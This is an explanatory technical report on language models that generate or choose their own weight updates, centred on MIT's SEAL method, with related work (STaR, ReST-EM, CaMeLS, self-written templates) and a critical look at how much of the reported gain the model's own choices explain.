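# Language models that generate and choose their own weight updates

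## What does it mean for a language model to choose its own weight updates?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them, and developers normally leave them unchanged once the model is in use. For most of the field's history, people determined how the weights change, either directly or through rules they wrote in advance. Researchers have since built systems in which the model's own output determines part of the change. The model may write the text it will next train on, choose the training settings, or specify which weights to change and by how much.

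A model chooses part of a weight update when its output determines that part, where otherwise a person or a fixed rule would. This doesn't require intention or awareness. The practical appeal is that such a model could learn new facts or skills without its developer retraining it from scratch. The work also draws on an older and broader idea, recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at a task and, by the same changes, better at improving itself. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces that idea to a 1966 publication by Good.

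### Weights and the ways of changing them

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight that controls how strongly one unit's activity affects the next. The weights start out random. Training then changes them in many small steps. A loss function puts a number on how wrong the model's outputs are, and the gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which that loss would rise if the weight went up slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, write the standard rule as

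θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − αₜ∇f(θₜ)

where θ stands for all the weights, f for the loss and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient 2 and the learning rate 0.01, the new weight is 0.48. The rule leaves a good deal open: which examples go into the loss, how large α should be, how many steps to take. Somebody or something has to settle those, and most of what follows concerns who does.

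Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Each example is usually an input x paired with a target text y, such as a question in English and the database query that answers it. Each training step raises log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the log-probability the model gives each target token, given the input and the target tokens before it. The model therefore learns to reproduce texts that somebody has supplied.

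Reinforcement learning needs no target text. The model generates outputs, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the simplest form, the gradient is the average of r · ∇log P(output | prompt), where r is the reward. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and three of eight sampled answers are right. The five wrong answers add nothing to the gradient, so the update is ordinary fine-tuning on the three right ones. The boundary between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning is therefore less sharp than it may seem, and "the model trains on its own text" is a weak claim by itself because it is true of any model in reinforcement learning.

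Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, and many of the experiments on self-chosen updates use a cheaper form called a LoRA adapter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and add to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A layer that used to compute h = W₀x now computes

h = W₀x + BAx

and training changes only B and A. (In practice a constant, α/r, scales the added term; this α is unrelated to the learning rate.) B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins exactly where the original left off. The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and an adapter for a matrix with n_in inputs and n_out outputs has r(n_in + n_out) numbers. Take the sizes that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives as examples, a dimension of 4096 and a rank of 8. The full matrix has 4096 × 4096, or about 16.8 million, entries;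 the adapter has 8 × 8192 = 65,536, which is 1/256 as many. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 and adapting only some of the matrices.

An adapter also takes little computation to undo, which matters once a model proposes many updates and some of them are bad. One can merge the adapter into the original matrix by storing W₀ + BA, and remove it by subtracting BA, provided one has kept B and A.

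Updating a model's weights differs from giving it information in a prompt, which changes what the network computes on that occasion but leaves every weight as it was. The "memory" of many chat products doesn't change the weights either. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the product stores notes about the user in a separate database, which the model consults like an attached file. Telling a chatbot that it did well also leaves its weights unchanged. A weight update persists without the note and can affect how the model handles inputs unrelated to the text that led to it. These properties make updates useful, but they also make a bad update harder to notice than a bad note, which anyone can open and read.

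### Five decisions

Every weight update involves five decisions. In ordinary fine-tuning, people make all of them, even if software carries them out.

The first decision is whether the model should learn anything. People can make this decision themselves, as when a company finds that its model writes poor database queries and orders a training run. They can also design an automatic trigger, so that nobody has to approve each change. Transformer describes Titans, a Google design in which a small memory module changes its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main model stays frozen.

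Next, engineers collect or buy training examples, throw some away, and decide how to phrase the rest. Then they choose the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the rank of the adapter, and which layers to train. They also decide how to judge success, normally by the score on held-out problems, which are test problems not used to produce or select the update.

The decision to keep an update is separate from its score. If a model answers 140 of 200 questions correctly before an update and 142 after, its score has risen, but whether two extra answers justify replacing the old weights depends on how much the score varies by chance and what else the update may have damaged. The check used to make this decision is called the acceptance test.

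Systems hand some of these decisions to a model in five broad ways. With self-written data, a model turns a passage or a few examples into its own training text, and sometimes specifies the training settings too. The best-known case is SEAL, introduced in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025). With self-set exercises, a model makes up problems, attempts them, and trains on the outcome. A weight generator, or hypernetwork, is a second network that outputs the weight change itself. In direct weight editing, a model inspects a network's weights and changes them with code, without a gradient step. Finally, an agent (a model that can run programs and act on their output) can operate the whole training process much as an engineer would.

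The usual division of labour looks like this, though individual systems depart from it:

| Route | Whether to learn | Data | Settings | How success is judged | Whether to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | People | People | People | People | People |
| Self-written data | People | Model, from material people supply | People, sometimes the model | Test questions from people | Fixed rule |
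| Self-set exercises | People | Model | People | A checking program, or the model's own answers | Fixed rule or people |
| Weight generator | People | People supply a text or task description | None at the time of use; a second network computes the change | People | People |
| Direct weight editing | People | Practice questions from people; sometimes the model writes its own | Model picks which numbers to change and how | Mostly questions from people | Fixed rule or the model |
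| Agent that runs training | People set the task | Model | Model | Final test from people; interim checks by the model | Model, within limits people set |

The first column hardly varies. In the usual experiment a researcher starts the loop and the model has no option of declining to learn.

The column on judging deserves the most attention because whoever writes the test decides which updates count as improvements. Over many rounds, those decisions steer the model even when its own output determines everything else. People have considerable control when they supply questions with known answers, but less when the model grades itself. Zweiger and colleagues cite methods that reward an answer for agreeing with the majority of the model's answers, or for the model's confidence in it. They argue that all such methods are limited by the model's current ability to evaluate.

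*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently, into a cycle of data acquisition, data selection, model optimization and inference refinement, with automatic evaluation throughout. The two data stages correspond to the second decision above and optimization to the third. Inference refinement improves answers without changing the weights, so it falls outside this report's subject. The framework has no separate stage for deciding whether to update or for discarding an update. The paper counts a loop as "self-improvement" if it runs without continuous human supervision, even when external checkers or teacher models take part. That definition is reasonable for the paper's purpose, but an automated loop may still give the model little choice over its updates. It can run for weeks without human intervention while the model's output determines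 almost nothing about the update except the wording of some training examples.

### Earlier work

The idea is older than language models. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed systems in 1987 in which an evolutionary process would improve the learning procedure along with the solutions it finds. His 1993 paper *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* described a neural network that could read and rewrite all of its own weights.

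The mechanism is quite concrete. Every connection gets a binary address, and the network has output units that spell out an address. One group of these units selects a connection to read, whose weight then arrives at a special input unit. A second group selects a connection to change, and one further output gives the amount Δ:

new weight = old weight + Δ · g(distance between this connection's address and the selected one)

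The function g is close to 1 when the addresses match and close to 0 otherwise, so the network can alter one weight and leave the rest. A network with a million connections would need only 20 units to represent an address. The network also receives its errors as inputs. The connections used for addressing also have addresses, so the network can in principle change how it modifies its own weights.

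Even in this design, people made some of the decisions. Ordinary gradient descent found the starting weights, and a conventional error measure was the only definition of success. Schmidhuber called the design a thought experiment and reported no trained network. He listed heavy computation and many poor local solutions among its drawbacks. Andrychowicz and colleagues later also complained that such generality makes the learning rules very hard to train. In *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (2022), Irie, Schlag and colleagues noted that these networks had still received little practical study.

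Researchers got further by giving the learner less freedom. This work is generally called meta-learning, or learning to learn. Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a small network to compute each step from the gradient, replacing the hand-written step −α∇f. This learned rule beat standard optimizers on the kinds of problem it had trained on. It also worked on networks with more units or an additional layer, but it stopped working when the researchers changed the type of unit.

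Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, left the step alone and trained the starting point. Their method has two loops. The inner loop takes the current weights θ and applies one or a few gradient steps on task i:

θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop then adjusts θ to minimize the sum of the losses Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ) over many tasks, measured on fresh examples. Because these losses are measured after the update, the original weights may do badly on every task and still be good weights, if a single step from them produces weights that do well. Later systems that train a model to propose its own updates use the same pattern, in which an inner loop applies an update and an outer loop trains the proposer according to how the updated model performs.

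*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, trained a language model on its own text. The researchers began with a large set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The model wrote reasoning and an answer for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to the right answer. They then repeated the process, using the improved model to write new reasoning but starting each round of fine-tuning from the original weights to avoid overfitting.

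On its own, this loop stalls because questions the model cannot solve never contribute training data. So for each question the model got wrong, the researchers gave it the right answer as a hint, asked it to reason towards that answer, and removed the hint before training on the result. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model with 6 billion weights trained this way reached 72.5%. The same model fine-tuned to give answers directly scored 12.5 points lower, and a fine-tuned model thirty times larger scored 73.0%.

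STaR gives the model little control over the five decisions. People supplied the questions, the answers and the filtering rule, and set the training schedule (40 steps in the first round, 20% more in each later round), while the model wrote the reasoning. The filter checks only whether the reasoning ended in the right answer, not whether training on it improved the model, and a sound solution to an easy problem may teach the model nothing. SEAL combines STaR's self-written text with the outer loop of Finn and colleagues by rewarding the model for each piece of training text according to how well the model performs after training on it.

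## How is a model trained to write its own updates?

SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs) trains a model to write its own fine-tuning data. Zweiger and colleagues at MIT had a model write several candidate texts about the same material and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each. They tested the copies, then trained the model to write more texts like the ones that had worked. They call each text a self-edit because it specifies the data, and sometimes the settings, for updating the model's own weights.

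Each task has a context C and an evaluation τ. In one of their two experiments, C is a passage from Wikipedia and τ is a set of questions about it with reference answers. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task (C, τ).
2. Show the model C, but not τ, and sample a self-edit SE.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on SE, which turns its weights θ into θ′.
4. Test the copy on τ. In the passage experiment, the copy no longer has the passage in its prompt.
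5. Convert the result into a reward r.
6. Update θ so that the model becomes more likely to write self-edits that earn a reward.

*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) classes SEAL as meta-learning because its outer loop runs around an inner loop, step 3.

The inner loop is meant to put a passage's content into the weights, but SEAL discards the adapted weights after each episode, as *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) points out. Only the outer loop's changes persist, and they are meant to make the model better at writing training data. After this training, the model can write a self-edit for a new passage and be fine-tuned on it in a single round. This requires no test questions, though they are needed to find out whether the update worked.

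The model answered human-written questions from a public dataset called SQuAD, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marked the answers. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* compares self-edits to a student's study sheets, but slightly overstates the model's role when it describes the model as quizzing itself.

### Two kinds of self-edit

Zweiger and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, to list implications of each passage. Suppose a passage reports that a bridge opened in 1932 and replaced a ferry. The model might write "Before 1932, travellers crossed the river by ferry" on one line and "The ferry is older than the bridge" on the next. The researchers treated each line as a separate document and trained a LoRA adapter of rank 32 on them for ten passes. They took the format from earlier work on deductive closure training, which fine-tunes models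 on the logical consequences of a fact.

The model controls only part of this process. Zweiger and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of passes and the adapter's rank by searching over a range of values, and they wrote the instruction to list implications. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) describe this as filling in a human-designed template. They built a version in which the model writes the template and picks some of the settings too. They also note that SEAL's released code adds the original passage to the model's list before fine-tuning. They left the passage out of their own experiments because a gain might otherwise come from repeated exposure to it rather than from what the model wrote.

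The second experiment uses puzzles from ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Because these pairs make a very small training set, an existing method by Akyürek and colleagues creates more pairs by rotating, flipping or resizing the grids, then fine-tunes the model on the enlarged set before it attempts the puzzle.

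A self-edit for ARC configures this method. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, sees the example pairs and fills in a short form with these fields:

- four yes-or-no choices about which groups of transformations to use (basic, size, chained and repeated);
- whether the loss counts every token or only the tokens of the output grid;
- the learning rate;
- the number of passes over the data.

The form contains no training text, because functions that people wrote earlier produce the data. Apart from the two numbers, it allows only 2⁴ × 2 = 32 combinations. In the passage experiment, the model writes the text and people fix the settings, whereas in the puzzle experiment the model chooses settings and transformations by filling in the form. The SEAL framework would allow a self-edit to contain both free text and a learning rate, but neither experiment tried this.

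### From a test score to a gradient

The outer loop maximizes the average reward, which is the same as minimizing

L(θ) = −E₍C,τ₎ [ E_SE∼p_θ(·|C) [ r(SE, τ, θ) ] ]

Here E stands for an average. The inner average runs over the self-edits that the current model might write for a context, and the outer one over tasks. The reward is binary:

r = 1 if fine-tuning on SE improves the model's performance on τ, and r = 0 otherwise.

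Each experiment departs slightly from this definition. For a puzzle, the reward is 1 if the fine-tuned copy produces the correct grid. For a passage, the model writes five self-edits, and only the one that leads to the highest average accuracy gets the reward. A round of 50 passages therefore yields exactly 50 successful examples, even if the best self-edit for some passages did not improve the model.

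The weights θ enter the objective in two places, because they determine both which self-edits the model writes and what fine-tuning on a given self-edit does to it. Differentiating the average reward for one context therefore gives two terms:

∇E[r] = E[ r · ∇log p_θ(SE | C) ] + E[ ∇r ]

Following the first term makes rewarded self-edits more likely, so the model becomes a better writer. Following the second would change the model so that the same self-edits worked better on it, which would make it a better learner. Zweiger and colleagues cannot compute that second term, since the reward comes from marking generated answers right or wrong and isn't differentiable. They drop it by treating the reward as fixed. With N contexts and M self-edits for each, the estimate for the loss becomes

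∇L ≈ −(1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ∇log p_θ(SEᵢⱼ | Cᵢ)

When the reward is 0 or 1, the gradient estimate is the same as for fine-tuning on the successful self-edits, apart from a scale factor. For example, if five self-edits for one context have rewards 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, and gⱼ is the gradient of the log-probability of self-edit j, then the estimate is (g₂ + g₄ + g₅)/5, ignoring the minus sign. Fine-tuning on only the three successes gives (g₂ + g₄ + g₅)/3. Both point in the same direction, and changing the learning rate can make up for the difference in size. The same is true for any number of contexts because both sums weight all successful self-edits equally.

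SEAL therefore needs no special machinery in its outer loop. It uses ReST-EM, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, developed for mathematics and programming problems. Their method repeats STaR's cycle of filtering and fine-tuning, but it samples many solutions to each problem and gives the model no hints. "EM" refers to expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. In the E-step, one reweights the current model's outputs by their reward:

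q(y | x) ∝ r(x, y) · p_θₜ(y | x)

With a binary reward, q is the distribution of the model's own outputs with the failures removed. The M-step fits the model to q by maximizing the average of r · log p_θ(y | x) over the samples already collected.

The EM view matters because the gradient argument strictly covers only the first step. After that, the samples come from an earlier version of the model. SEAL's outer fine-tuning takes ten steps, going through 50 examples twice in batches of ten. Singh and colleagues show that a model can train on a fixed set of samples for many steps and still make progress. Each round of E-step and M-step raises a lower bound on the log-probability of a high reward, or leaves it unchanged. Their proof assumes that a given answer to a given problem always earns the same reward. This is reasonable for mathematics, where a solution's correctness doesn't depend on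 which model wrote it. SEAL's reward also depends on the model's weights, so the guarantee doesn't apply to SEAL.

### Why old samples go stale

Suppose a model answers one of five questions about a passage correctly, then three after fine-tuning on a self-edit. The self-edit gets a reward of 1 because it improved the model. If a later version of the model already answers three correctly before fine-tuning on the same self-edit, and still answers three afterward, the reward is 0. The reward for a self-edit could also change from 0 to 1 if outer training had made the model more responsive to that style of text.

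In reinforcement learning terms, the state that determines the reward is the pair (C, θ), but the model sees only C because billions of weights can't fit in a prompt. A stored record of context, self-edit and reward may therefore be wrong for the current model, with nothing in the record to show it. Zweiger and colleagues address this by training on-policy. In every round, the current model writes new self-edits, and they measure the rewards on copies of that model. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the rewards are measured at the start of the round and the ten outer steps then change the weights.

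The SEAL researchers also tried two widely used on-policy algorithms, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) and PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), but dropped both because training was unstable. They don't explain the instability, but a plausible cause is that both algorithms compare each output with a baseline, such as the average of its group, and make outputs below the baseline less likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains how such negative examples can ruin a model. The log-probability of a text has a maximum of 0 but no minimum, so an objective that rewards making some text less likely can keep improving while the model deteriorates. Removing the negative examples puts an upper bound on the objective, and training becomes stable. SEAL's noisy and changing reward may well have contributed too. ReST-EM avoids the problem by ignoring self-edits that damage the model,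 but this also means that the outer update learns nothing from them.

One model could write the self-edits and another could learn from them. Zweiger and colleagues describe this teacher-student variant, though they used a single model in their own experiments. The teacher's reward would depend on how much its self-edits improved the student. This would simplify the mathematics, because the teacher's weights would affect which self-edits it wrote but not what any given self-edit did to the student. The term that SEAL drops from the gradient would therefore be exactly zero. Rewards would also remain valid from round to round if the student started every episode from the same weights. But the system would be less self-adapting, because the model that learned to write updates would not be the one receiving them.

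### What one round costs

SEAL must fine-tune and test a model to get a single reward. Rewards in other kinds of reinforcement learning take far less computation. A program can often check a mathematical answer by matching text, and a reward based on human preferences typically takes one pass through a model.

In a round of the passage experiment, the model writes 5 self-edits for each of 50 passages, or 250 in all. Zweiger and colleagues report that evaluating a self-edit once takes 30 to 45 seconds. They evaluated each one three times with different random seeds and averaged the results, so a round required 750 fine-tuned copies of the model and took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. They kept 50 of the 250 self-edits.

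Averaging over three runs helps because a single test has few questions. The passages used for the final evaluation have about five each (974 questions for 200 passages). If the training passages have similar numbers, one answer changes a copy's score by about 20 percentage points, and the self-edit chosen from five will sometimes have scored highest by chance. Three runs reduce this noise but triple the computation.

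The puzzle experiment was smaller. The model wrote 15 self-edits for each of 11 puzzles, for a total of 165 fine-tuning runs, and the whole outer loop took two to three hours on one processor. The researchers kept every self-edit that led to a correct answer and required no more than 375 training steps. They chose puzzles that the model could solve when fine-tuned with good settings, so that some self-edits could succeed. The reward was binary, so the model could not learn from a puzzle if all 15 of its self-edits failed.

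The compute required helps explain why the experiments used small models and few tasks, and why the passage experiment ran for only two rounds. More rounds might not have helped much. Singh and colleagues also found diminishing gains after a couple of ReST-EM rounds on mathematics and code, and suspected overfitting to a limited set of problems. Once the outer loop is finished, adapting to a new passage takes much less compute, because it needs only one self-edit and one fine-tuning run.

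### What the reward leaves out

SEAL's reward measures only accuracy on τ. If the list of implications for the bridge passage includes the false claim that the bridge was the longest in the world, and no question concerns its length, the self-edit can earn the same reward as an accurate one. The reward also doesn't change if the fine-tuned copy has become worse at arithmetic, ruder, or more willing to help with a dangerous request. Speaking to MIT News, Zweiger hoped for study sheets with the right length and "the proper diversity of information", but these properties raise the reward only if they lead to more correct answers.

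Discarding the copies makes the reward even less likely to reflect such damage. If the next task started from one of these copies, a harmful side effect might lower later scores and so affect the reward indirectly. In SEAL, however, every episode in a round starts from the same undamaged weights. Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that they did not train for retention. In their separate test of successive updates, performance on earlier passages gradually declined.

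An older method shows that the outer loop can include more than task accuracy. In *Meta-Learning Online Adaptation of Language Models*, Hu, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning a model on a stream of articles barely improved its answers to questions about them. They suspected that the wrong words dominated the gradient. In "The UK Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak. Reports suggest", an outdated model may give "Rishi" a fairly high probability, since he was already a well-known politician. It will give "Reports" a lower one, because almost any word can begin a sentence. The uninformative word therefore has a higher loss and tends to contribute more to the update.

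Their method, CaMeLS (Context-aware Meta-learned Loss Scaling), leaves the article as it is and learns how much each token should count. A small second model gives every token xₜ a weight wₜ, and the inner loop takes a step on the weighted loss:

θ′ = θ − α∇ Σₜ wₜ · (−log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁))

The outer loop trains the weighting model so that the updated model gives a higher probability to the right answer to a question about the article. Since that probability is differentiable, the gradient can pass back through the update to each token's weight. SEAL's reward, by contrast, is a single bit for a whole self-edit. Most of the learned weights were either high or low, and the high ones were most often on proper nouns and numbers. Context mattered as well, since most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers gave every token the average weight for its part of speech.

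Differentiating through the update takes a lot of memory, which grows with the size of the model and the number of inner steps. The CaMeLS weighting model was therefore trained with a stand-in of 82 million weights, and it still worked when used on a model more than 70 times larger. SEAL needs no gradient through the inner loop, only the score that fine-tuning produces, so its self-edits can be free text or a list of settings, whereas CaMeLS can only adjust the emphasis within text that somebody else wrote.

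The outer loss in CaMeLS also has a second part:

−log p_θ′(y | q) + 0.1 · L_loc

where q is the question and y its answer. L_loc measures how far the update has shifted the model's predictions on unrelated web text, by summing the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the old and new predictions. An update that teaches the right answer but disturbs everything else therefore scores worse. The researchers also trained the weighting model on sequences of six updates, and usually carried the resulting weights over into the next episode, so side effects could accumulate and affect the loss. Even with these measures, the updated models slowly got worse at unrelated questions.

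Similarly, Zweiger and colleagues suggest a reward for SEAL that penalizes updates that worsen performance on earlier tasks. Someone would have to choose those tasks, and each added test would have to run on all 750 copies of the model in every round.

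## How much do self-edits help, and does the model's choice explain the gain?

In SEAL's passage experiment, self-edits raised accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on the passage alone. The lists of implications the model wrote before outer-loop training account for 6.2 of those points, and two rounds of that training added the other 7.3.

Zweiger and colleagues tested self-edits on 974 questions about 200 passages that were not used in the outer loop. The model answered without seeing the passages. In one version of the test, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model for each passage, and in the other they fine-tuned a single copy on all 200.

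| What Qwen2.5-7B trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own implications, before outer training | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own implications, after outer training (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone barely helps, so the training data needs to restate the same facts in other words. With single passages, SEAL's data leads GPT-4.1's by 0.7 points, or about seven of 974 questions. That lead is too small to show that SEAL's data is better, but outer training did bring a small model level with a much larger one at writing these lists.

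The outer loop adds only 2.8 points when the model learns all 200 passages together, possibly because the researchers pooled five self-edits per passage in this version, so the untrained model's text already covered more of each passage. Outer training rewarded self-edits for only one passage at a time, so the gain means that some of what the model learned carried over to learning many passages together.

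The ranking in the last column may have changed, because Zweiger and colleagues revised the paper after publishing these scores in June 2025. SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)*, a secondary summary, gives 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data with 200 passages. These figures probably come from the revision. If they are correct, GPT-4.1's data was slightly better than SEAL's.

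### What the instruction contributes

Every self-edit in that table answers the same short instruction, which asks for a list of implications. Zweiger and colleagues also tried four other instructions with single passages:

| Instruction to the model | Before outer training | After one round | After two rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List implications | 39.7% | 43.7% | 47.0% | +7.3 |
| Write a long list of implications | 49.3% | 52.4% | 51.8% | +2.5 |
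| Write a very long list of implications | 45.0% | 51.5% | 52.1% | +7.1 |
| Rewrite the passage in a few different ways | 49.4% | 55.3% | 55.6% | +6.2 |
| Rewrite it as questions and answers | 37.3% | 42.8% | 48.7% | +11.4 |

Asking for a "long list" instead of a "list" raised the untrained model's score by 9.6 points. Two rounds of outer training with the original wording raised it by less and took 1,500 trial fine-tuning runs. Asking for rewrites worked about as well as asking for a long list. Either change puts the untrained model ahead of both SEAL's headline 47.0% and GPT-4.1, which was given only the plain instruction.

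Outer training still improved the results for every instruction. Zweiger and colleagues report gains of roughly 6 to 11 points in all cases, although the gain for the long list was 2.5. The best result, 55.6%, is 22.1 points above training on the bare passage. The untrained model's rewrites account for 15.9 of those points, so most of the gain comes from rewriting the passage with a good human-written instruction, and the outer loop adds a smaller but useful part.

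The outer loop may partly teach the model to write more. In the example that Zweiger and colleagues print, the self-edits become longer and more detailed from round to round, which is why they tried asking for longer lists. A longer list gives the model both more facts and more training, because each line gets one gradient step on each of ten passes. A list of 10 lines therefore produces 100 steps, and a list of 20 lines produces 200.

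Length is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because outer training added 7.1 points even when the model was already instructed to write a very long list. A cleaner test would hold the number of tokens and gradient steps constant, but the June 2025 results don't include one.

People's choice of format also matters at the other extreme. Cheong and colleagues took a further result from SEAL's published files, in which the model received the passage with no instruction. The SEAL researchers describe this as letting the model decide its own format. Training on the resulting text cut accuracy to 13.8%, less than half the untouched model's score. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, not trained to follow requests, so without an instruction it probably just continued the passage.

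Rewriting a small set of documents before training on them also predates SEAL. Yang (2026), in the Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes a form of this called synthetic continued pretraining. A language model expands a small collection of documents into a larger and more diverse set of texts, and the model meant to learn the material trains on those texts. The method, EntiGraph, prompts for text about the entities in the documents and the relations between them. People design the prompting scheme, and the model that writes the texts is not trained with a reward.

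Zweiger and colleagues say they build on this work, and they argue that training the model that writes the text could replace such hand-tuned strategies. SEAL should therefore be compared with the best hand-designed scheme that uses the same amount of compute, rather than with training on the passage alone. Their June 2025 comparison doesn't include EntiGraph, and the results with their own rewriting instruction show how much a better hand-written prompt can change the outcome.

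### Separating the writer from the learner

Even the 7.3 points that outer training adds may not all come from better text. The same model writes the text and is then trained on it, so outer training changes both how it writes and how it learns, though SEAL's gradient doesn't account for the effect on learning. Fine-tuning a model on 50 lists of Wikipedia-style facts could make it somewhat better at absorbing or recalling such facts, even if the lists it later writes are no better.

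Two further runs would separate these effects. In one, the original Qwen2.5-7B would learn from self-edits written by the trained model, and any gain over 39.7% would be due to the text. In the other, the trained model would learn from the original model's lists, and any gain would be due to a change in the learner. The trained model's score before it sees any self-edit would also help.

In a third run, the researchers could test the reward by training on a random one of the five self-edits for each passage instead of the best one. If accuracy rose by nearly as much, practice with the format would explain the gain, and the search for the most effective self-edit would have contributed little. The June 2025 paper includes none of these runs. The model's learned choice of text remains a plausible explanation for the 7.3 points, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

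### Eight puzzles

MIT News reported that SEAL lets a model choose its training data, learning rate and number of iterations. In SEAL's experiments, the model chose the learning rate and number of iterations only on the ARC puzzles, so only those results test that part of the claim.

The gain looks very large. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved none of the eight evaluation puzzles when it saw the example grids only in its prompt. Zweiger and colleagues also had the model write five self-edits per puzzle to configure its own fine-tuning. Before outer training, 8 of the 40 self-edits succeeded (20%), and after it, 29 of 40 did (72.5%).

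Five attempts at one puzzle aren't five independent trials, because if the method suits the puzzle, most of the attempts will tend to succeed. The model could have reached 29 successes by solving six puzzles nearly every time and the other two never, or by solving each of the eight three or four times out of five. The researchers don't break down the results by puzzle.

The researchers chose these eight puzzles, like the training puzzles, because the model could solve them with good settings. The results therefore can't be compared with ordinary ARC scores. This selection also largely explains the 100% they report for a human-designed configuration, which they treat as an upper bound.

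That configuration is a bigger problem for the idea that the model's choice matters. It is a single group of settings, with two passes over the data and a learning rate of 0.0001, and it works on all eight puzzles. A program that ignored the puzzle and always returned those settings would beat SEAL. Zweiger and colleagues justify their small training set by saying that the model only needs to learn "a fixed self-edit". The outer loop had to find one good default, and it mostly succeeded.

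The researchers don't report two comparisons that would help show whether the model fits its settings to each puzzle. The first would swap the self-edits around, so that each puzzle gets the settings written for another. If the success rate stayed near 72.5%, the model would have learned only a default. The second would take the configuration that did best on the eleven training puzzles and apply it to all eight evaluation puzzles. This would have taken very little extra work, because the researchers had already run 165 configurations on the training puzzles.

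### A model that writes its own instruction

In January 2026, Cheong and colleagues let the model write the instruction, a natural next step if people's instructions account for much of the gain. They used Qwen3-8B, a newer model that reasons before it answers. Earlier Qwen models often failed to produce anything usable.

In their version, the model writes a template before it sees any passage. The template contains an instruction for turning any passage into training text and six fine-tuning settings, including the learning rate, the number of passes and the adapter's rank. The model then applies the same template to every passage, so it can choose a general strategy for learning from text, but not a different one for a biography than for a passage on chemistry.

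In each round, the model wrote five templates and applied each one three times to each of 50 passages, producing 750 self-edits. The researchers tested these as in SEAL. For each passage, they kept the two templates that worked best, along with the best text from each, and trained the model on them.

In one version, the model had no record of earlier attempts. In the other, its prompt included an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far, with their scores. The researchers started the archive with four entries based on SEAL's results. They listed the rewriting instruction and the long list as the best, and repeating the passage word for word and an empty instruction as the worst.

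For comparison, they reran two of SEAL's fixed instructions with the same budget of 750 self-edits. The original passage was not added to the training text in any of the four conditions. The table gives accuracy on SEAL's 200 evaluation passages, with 95% confidence intervals of about 3 points either way for most entries.

| Rounds of outer training | Fixed: list implications | Fixed: rewrite | Model's template, no archive | Model's template, with archive |
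|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 50.3% | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| 1 | 26.3% | 46.9% | 27.9% | 39.5% |
| 2 | 23.9% | 45.6% | 27.9% | 45.1% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 43.6% | 28.1% | 37.7% |
| 4 | 27.4% | 40.7% | 28.7% | 36.5% |

The added freedom helped only over the weaker human instruction, which asked for a list of implications. With the archive, the model's templates beat that instruction by a wide margin from the first round on. They never beat the rewriting instruction, which did best with no outer training.

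The archive's contribution also came largely from humans. The model settled on templates that ask for paraphrases in several formats, followed by a list of implications, which roughly combines the two good examples in its prompt. None of its own templates ever displaced either example. The scores that marked those examples as good came from SEAL's results on the same 200 passages that Cheong and colleagues used for evaluation, so the passages were not strictly held out for this condition.

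Without the archive, the model came up with stranger ideas. Its templates asked for metaphors ("Photosynthesis is like a factory producing energy"), if-then statements and paradoxes. These are poor ways to learn specific facts, such as the year a bridge opened, and accuracy hardly changed. But the model was not choosing freely here either, because the researchers had prompted it to be creative, to prefer "high risk, high reward" instructions, and not to recreate the passage. This may have steered it away from plain rewriting, the approach that worked best. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about what a model would choose without those instructions.

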